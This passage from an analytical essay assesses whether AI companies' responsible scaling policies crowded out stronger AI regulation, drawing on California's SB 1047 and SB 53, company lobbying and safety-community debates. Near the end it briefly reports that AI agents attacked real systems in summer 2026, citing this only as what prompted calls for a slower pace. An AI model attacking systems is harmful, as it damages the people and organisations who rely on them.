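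## Whether voluntary policies displaced stronger rules

The 2023 critics thought an RSP could do harm even if the company kept every promise in it. Officials might read careful documents from the leading developers and conclude that the problem was under control, or they might copy company policy into law and go no further. simeon_c expected RSPs to be "negative by default" unless they were rebuilt on ordinary risk management.

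Advocates of responsible scaling policies also saw the danger that voluntary policies could displace stronger rules. METR said that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, as did Paul Christiano in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Karnofsky argued that company policies would become a legal minimum if political support for regulation was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

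That answer works only if the policies don't affect how much support there is. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence, argued in 2023 that they do. People kept telling them that there was now an acceptable way to continue scaling, and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping. They believed that many researchers privately wanted a halt but publicly endorsed RSPs because a halt seemed unrealistic, and that these endorsements helped make it unrealistic. One reader replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly campaign for $15. That reply addresses the charge of dishonesty but not the claim about political effects.

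Displacement could have happened in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

- Lawmakers felt reassured. Speeches, committee reports or veto messages would cite company policies as a reason to do less.
- Companies used their policies as an argument. Their letters and testimony against stricter bills would point to what they already did voluntarily.
- People and money moved. Researchers and funders who would otherwise have campaigned for regulation would have worked on capability tests and company commitments. This leaves the least evidence, because it depends on what they would have done instead.

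### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best test of how lawmakers and companies behaved, because both put their reasons in writing. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- secure the model before training it, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol;
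- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

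Cloud providers would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The state's attorney general could have sued developers and sought court orders against them. That puts the bill at level 4 of the stringency scale, with part of level 5.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the earlier bill's written policy, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the checks on cloud customers and the rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous. If voluntary policies displaced any rules in California, it was the ones SB 53 dropped.

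But SB 1047 drew heavily on responsible scaling. It grew out of SB 294, an outline Senator Wiener wrote after consulting METR's parent organisation, and the safety and security protocol it required was in effect a responsible scaling policy. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins eleven months after Anthropic published its first policy, so most Californian legislators did not think that voluntary policies made a strict law unnecessary. Wiener used the companies' promises as an argument for the bill.

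### What the companies told California

If having an RSP gave a company a reason to resist regulation, the companies with policies should have opposed SB 1047 more than the others did. The five best-known American developers don't fit that pattern:

| Developer | Published a framework by August 2024? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support |
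| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed |
| Google | Yes | Opposed |
| Meta | No | Opposed |
| xAI | No | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill |

Five companies are too few to prove much, but commercial interests and the views of individual leaders seem to explain their positions better than whether they had a framework.

OpenAI objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of the national security implications. It also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Neither argument depended on OpenAI having a Preparedness Framework.

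Anthropic's conduct comes closer to what the critics feared. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to remove most of the state's power to enforce safety standards before harm occurs. It wanted companies to write their own safety protocols and be liable if a catastrophe followed, with the quality of the protocol counting for or against them in court. Anthropic reasoned that the best safety practices were still changing, so an agency that set standards now might set the wrong ones.

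This argument uses the case for RSPs, that companies should experiment before governments legislate, to oppose a power in the bill. Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests. The amended bill dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's ability to seek penalties before anyone was hurt. A company without an RSP could have asked for the same changes, but Anthropic's policy gave it an example of the alternative to point to and made its commitment to safety more credible.

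Anthropic then used voluntary policies to argue for the amended bill. It wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It pointed out that several leading developers already had such policies, but that others had none or were vague about them, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own. Within a month, voluntary policies had been used to support both a request for weaker enforcement and an argument that voluntary action was not enough.

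Leahy and Gabe's testimony is more damning, though harder to check. They reported that Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that they had then met this framing "over and over again". They also wrote that everyone racing to build AGI used the RSP argument against them in meetings. They were campaigners describing private conversations, and they didn't say which politicians had changed their minds. Their account is still good evidence that company policies became a talking point against a halt. It doesn't establish that the talking point prevented a moratorium, which no legislature was close to passing.

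### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom did not argue in his veto message that companies were already doing enough, and nothing in it suggests that voluntary policies had reassured him. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

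Eight Californian Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. One of their main arguments was that methods for understanding and reducing the risks were still immature. This suggests that RSPs had not falsely reassured them, since anyone who thought company frameworks had solved the problem would have had no reason to make that argument.

Voluntary policies may also have displaced stronger rules indirectly. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of a system's actual risk, not on the cost and computing power of training it. In his comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka recalls that people promoted if-then commitments as more sensitive to risk than computing thresholds, which they thought would be too restrictive to win support. If that argument reached Newsom, advocates of responsible scaling may have helped discredit the only kind of threshold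 that a legislature could readily use.

There is no direct evidence that the case for RSPs reached Newsom. His complaint that SB 1047 missed smaller models is also common among people who have never heard of RSPs. He later signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to compute thresholds can't have been absolute. SB 53 required less of the developers above that threshold than SB 1047 did.

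### Lobbying, Washington and China

The technology industry would have fought SB 1047 even if no voluntary alternative had existed. Start-ups, investors and trade associations opposed it along with OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Opposition continued in 2025, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI.

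The change of administration cannot explain the veto, which came five weeks before the 2024 election, but it explains much more of what happened in Washington. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and later tried to stop the states from regulating AI.

Competition with China worked against strict rules under both parties, and even companies that wanted regulation appealed to it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it funded a political group that supports AI rules. In it, Anthropic asked for flexible regulation that would "keep America ahead in the AI race". The commenter read this as a request not to bind Anthropic in advance to decisions that could hurt it. Anthropic may sincerely believe both that AI needs regulation and that America must stay ahead, but a legislator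 who accepts the second point has a reason to avoid any rule that could halt a training run.

Federal licensing is the strongest example of a proposal that faded while RSPs spread. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. That September, shortly before Anthropic published its policy, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose AI. Congress never adopted the proposal, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Later that year the two senators introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing before deployment, which has not become law. The main licences in Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act are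 for the organisations that check AI developers, not for the developers. RSPs may have made licensing seem less urgent, but Altman stated his new position at a hearing on winning the AI race, which suggests that competition was the reason for his change. The safety community was also divided on licensing. Habryka, who wanted direct restrictions on AI development, guessed that a licensing regime would backfire.

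### Where the people and money went

The best-developed argument that voluntary policies displaced stronger rules concerns the AI safety community's own choices. When Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, Habryka argued in the comments that the community had taken the wrong path three years earlier. He said it could have told policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and asked them to slow it down directly, but it instead put most of its resources into conditional commitments. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research developed tests for whether the conditions had been met, while people inside companies and governments worked on what should happen if they were.

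Habryka estimated that the effort took up around 60% of talent and funding. He called it "a huge waste of resources" and wrote that if-then commitments were dead. The direct regulation he had in mind included liability for harms, moratoriums on building data centres, taxes on chips and extensive auditing requirements. He thought that demanding an immediate global pause in 2023 would also have wasted campaigners' time.

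Habryka's 60% figure is an impression, and it is hard to reconcile with his other estimates. He thought that nearly half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic. After Karnofsky objected, Habryka lowered his estimate of how much of Anthropic's work the RSP had driven to 15–20%. On those numbers, Anthropic's RSP-driven work would make up at most 10% of the whole community's effort. To reach 60% by headcount, practically everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on evaluations and commitments, and nobody claims that they did. The figure is more plausible if it leaves out the AI companies, as Habryka seems to have intended, but then it describes only about half the field.

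METR's founder, Beth Barnes, objected to the suggestion that her organisation had absorbed so many people. She wrote that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed fourteen staff with earlier ties to the field. Barnes replied that several of them had come straight from university, some had worked in grantmaking or other non-technical jobs, and others had joined only recently. By contrast, she said, she could name more than two dozen experienced safety researchers at Anthropic from memory. The other commenter still thought her original claim was overstated.

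The argument about technical staff partly missed Habryka's point. He considered technical safety research one of the less valuable uses of an extra person, and thought good communicators and organisers were scarcer. Whether RSPs displaced stronger rules depends partly on whether such people joined METR and Apollo instead of lobbying or campaigning. Barnes thought at least one large funder employed more of them than METR did. Neither she nor Habryka offered evidence about what METR's staff would have done without RSPs.

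Karnofsky also disputed the history. He wrote that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and drew more resources at nearly every point. He also thought that evaluations were useful without any commitment, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka replied that evaluations became fashionable at about the same time as RSPs. He remembered the case for RSPs being central to many conversations with people considering joining METR or Apollo, and he had also assessed both organisations for grants. His account is therefore useful evidence of why people joined, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen advocacy instead.

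Some evaluation work also helped the case for stricter rules. Barnes said METR aims to tell the world how dangerous current AI systems are, review companies' safety measures independently, and be ready to inform a stronger political response if one comes. METR's challenge to Anthropic's Risk Report in November 2026 is an example. Campaigners could use METR's findings to argue for tighter regulation, whatever happened to the commitments the tests were first meant to support.

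### Whether direct regulation would have done better

Karnofsky accepted that support for slowing AI had fallen far short of his hopes, and that this made some of the original hopes for RSPs look untenable. But he thought it counted even more against the movement for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs or in rules meant to slow AI immediately, and more interest in rules based on evaluations and if-then commitments. Companies had also made other policies possible, including much of what governments had passed, by testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards.

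Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from the record. He had heard members of Congress propose direct restrictions far more often than conditional ones, and cited SB 1047's liability rules and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres. He also thought the EU's AI Act was closer to direct regulation, because its duties apply to every frontier developer from the start. He knew of no workable proposal for building capability tests into law, and claimed that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments.

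That last claim is wrong as it stands, since the Seoul signatories accepted such a commitment. His examples are also more mixed than he suggests. SB 1047 combined liability with a conditional duty to withhold dangerous models. In Europe, the duties begin at a computing threshold, but the Code of Practice adds if-then commitments. Of the laws that passed or came close, the two strictest therefore combined direct and conditional rules. This weakens both the idea that the two approaches compete for the same political support and Karnofsky's claim that there was little demand for direct rules.

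Habryka makes a stronger case that campaigners should have spent more time telling policymakers plainly about the risk of extinction. In his experience, almost every policymaker who seriously engaged with the subject concluded that preventing superintelligence was the top priority. Policymakers who engage seriously aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show that a campaign would have persuaded a majority. Another commenter, who had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would have welcomed an unconditional pause, found no interest in either. They still thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to lobbying and public awareness, because political support was what was really lacking.

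Evan Hubinger, whose 2023 post had offered the most ambitious plan for RSPs, also conceded that people should now think less of that plan. He wrote that it had always depended on RSPs turning into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He meant regulation strong enough to enforce a pause, and no American law comes close to that. His claim would be too pessimistic if applied to regulation in general, given the rules already in force in Europe.

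Another commenter, who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs in the past, conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about why. But the commenter rejected significant parts of what Habryka was now saying, so the concession applied to the earlier argument over RSPs, not to the claim that they had crowded out better work. Some early doubts were about whether the policies had any content. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue between Habryka and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, one of them called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Anthropic dropped its higher requirements before they applied, which is good evidence for that worry.

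### Whether a pause was available in 2023

How much RSPs could have displaced depends on how much support stronger rules had. In a comment on Karnofsky's October 2023 post, Geoffrey Miller argued that surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, and that public stigma could slow the industry even without new laws. Greenblatt thought the public might support a halt to training larger models, but not the broader pause Karnofsky preferred, which would also stop work on better chips. He expected a ban lasting more than ten years to effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, causing huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market.

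Karnofsky thought a partial pause would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and it did nothing to slow work on hardware or algorithms. Researchers might then make very rapid progress once it ended. Trump revoked Biden's much milder order within hours of taking office in January 2025, so a pause that depended on a similar order would almost certainly have ended by then.

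Only an act of Congress could have lasted, and Congress has not passed even a transparency law for frontier AI. Advocates of a pause can answer that Congress might have acted differently if the whole safety community had asked for a pause while public concern was growing fastest. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* partly supports them. Karnofsky describes late 2023 as roughly when aggressive regulation seemed most likely, so the community may have been promoting voluntary policies at the best time to ask for a pause. But he also thinks a pause then would have been worse than a later one, because it would have denied researchers the chance to learn from more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

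### After Anthropic dropped its commitment

Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 offers a rough test of the reassurance theory. If the company's promise to pause had been holding back stronger laws, removing it should have made such laws easier to pass. Karnofsky expected regulators to take a mixed message from the change. They might conclude that company statements about safety were empty talk and not worth building policy on, or that companies could not keep the risks low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were mostly true, and wrote that "we can't leave this up to the companies". One reader complained that such an important sentence appeared two-thirds of the way through a long post.

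Later events fit the theory only loosely. Illinois adopted compulsory audits less than five months later. But California's legislature had considered audits in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's commitment was still in place, so legislators didn't have to wait for the commitment to end before taking up the idea. The calls for a slower pace became loud only after AI agents attacked real systems in the summer.

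Those calls are the best evidence against the harshest version of the charge, that RSPs existed to protect companies from any demand to slow down. Leahy and Gabe had accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of using the RSP to make a moratorium look extreme. But in September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November he recommended a waiting period for the whole industry.

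The same events also partly support the critics. Anthropic's own waiting period was much shorter than the one Amodei recommended, and the state legislators responded to the summer's events by asking the companies for a pacing agreement. The legislators had little power to impose a slowdown themselves, but turning first to a promise from the companies is the habit the 2023 critics worried about.

### What the evidence can settle

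The California documents nearly rule out the strong claim that SB 1047 failed because voluntary policies had satisfied Governor Newsom. But they can't show what his advisers heard in private, whether he would have felt more pressure to sign if the leading developers had looked less responsible, or how many capable people would have become lobbyists if METR had not been hiring. Comparing two similar countries, one with RSPs and one without, might have helped, but the policies came from a handful of companies that operate nearly everywhere.

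Comparing the European and American results provides some, though weaker, evidence. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington had access to the same company frameworks, but the outcomes ranged from a binding duty to manage risk to almost nothing. Local politics therefore mattered much more than the existence of the frameworks. If RSPs strongly tended to crowd out regulation, the EU's rules should have been less strict than they are.

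Karnofsky's two-part forecast has held up fairly well. In Europe, where support for regulation was strong, company practice became part of the legal minimum. Washington had weak support for regulation and got only voluntary promises. Support in California was between the two, and the law it eventually passed, SB 53, was close to what companies already did. Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for the European and American laws, but such frameworks can also limit what a legislature requires, and SB 53 shows some sign of that.

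On balance, RSPs probably helped weak and moderate regulation pass and had little effect on whether the strictest proposals passed. Prediction 6 is therefore more right than wrong about legislation, but it is least well supported on the safety community's own efforts. RSPs and evaluations attracted people and money in late 2023, when a campaign for direct limits would have had its best chance of succeeding. That chance was probably small, but hardly anyone with influence attempted such a campaign.
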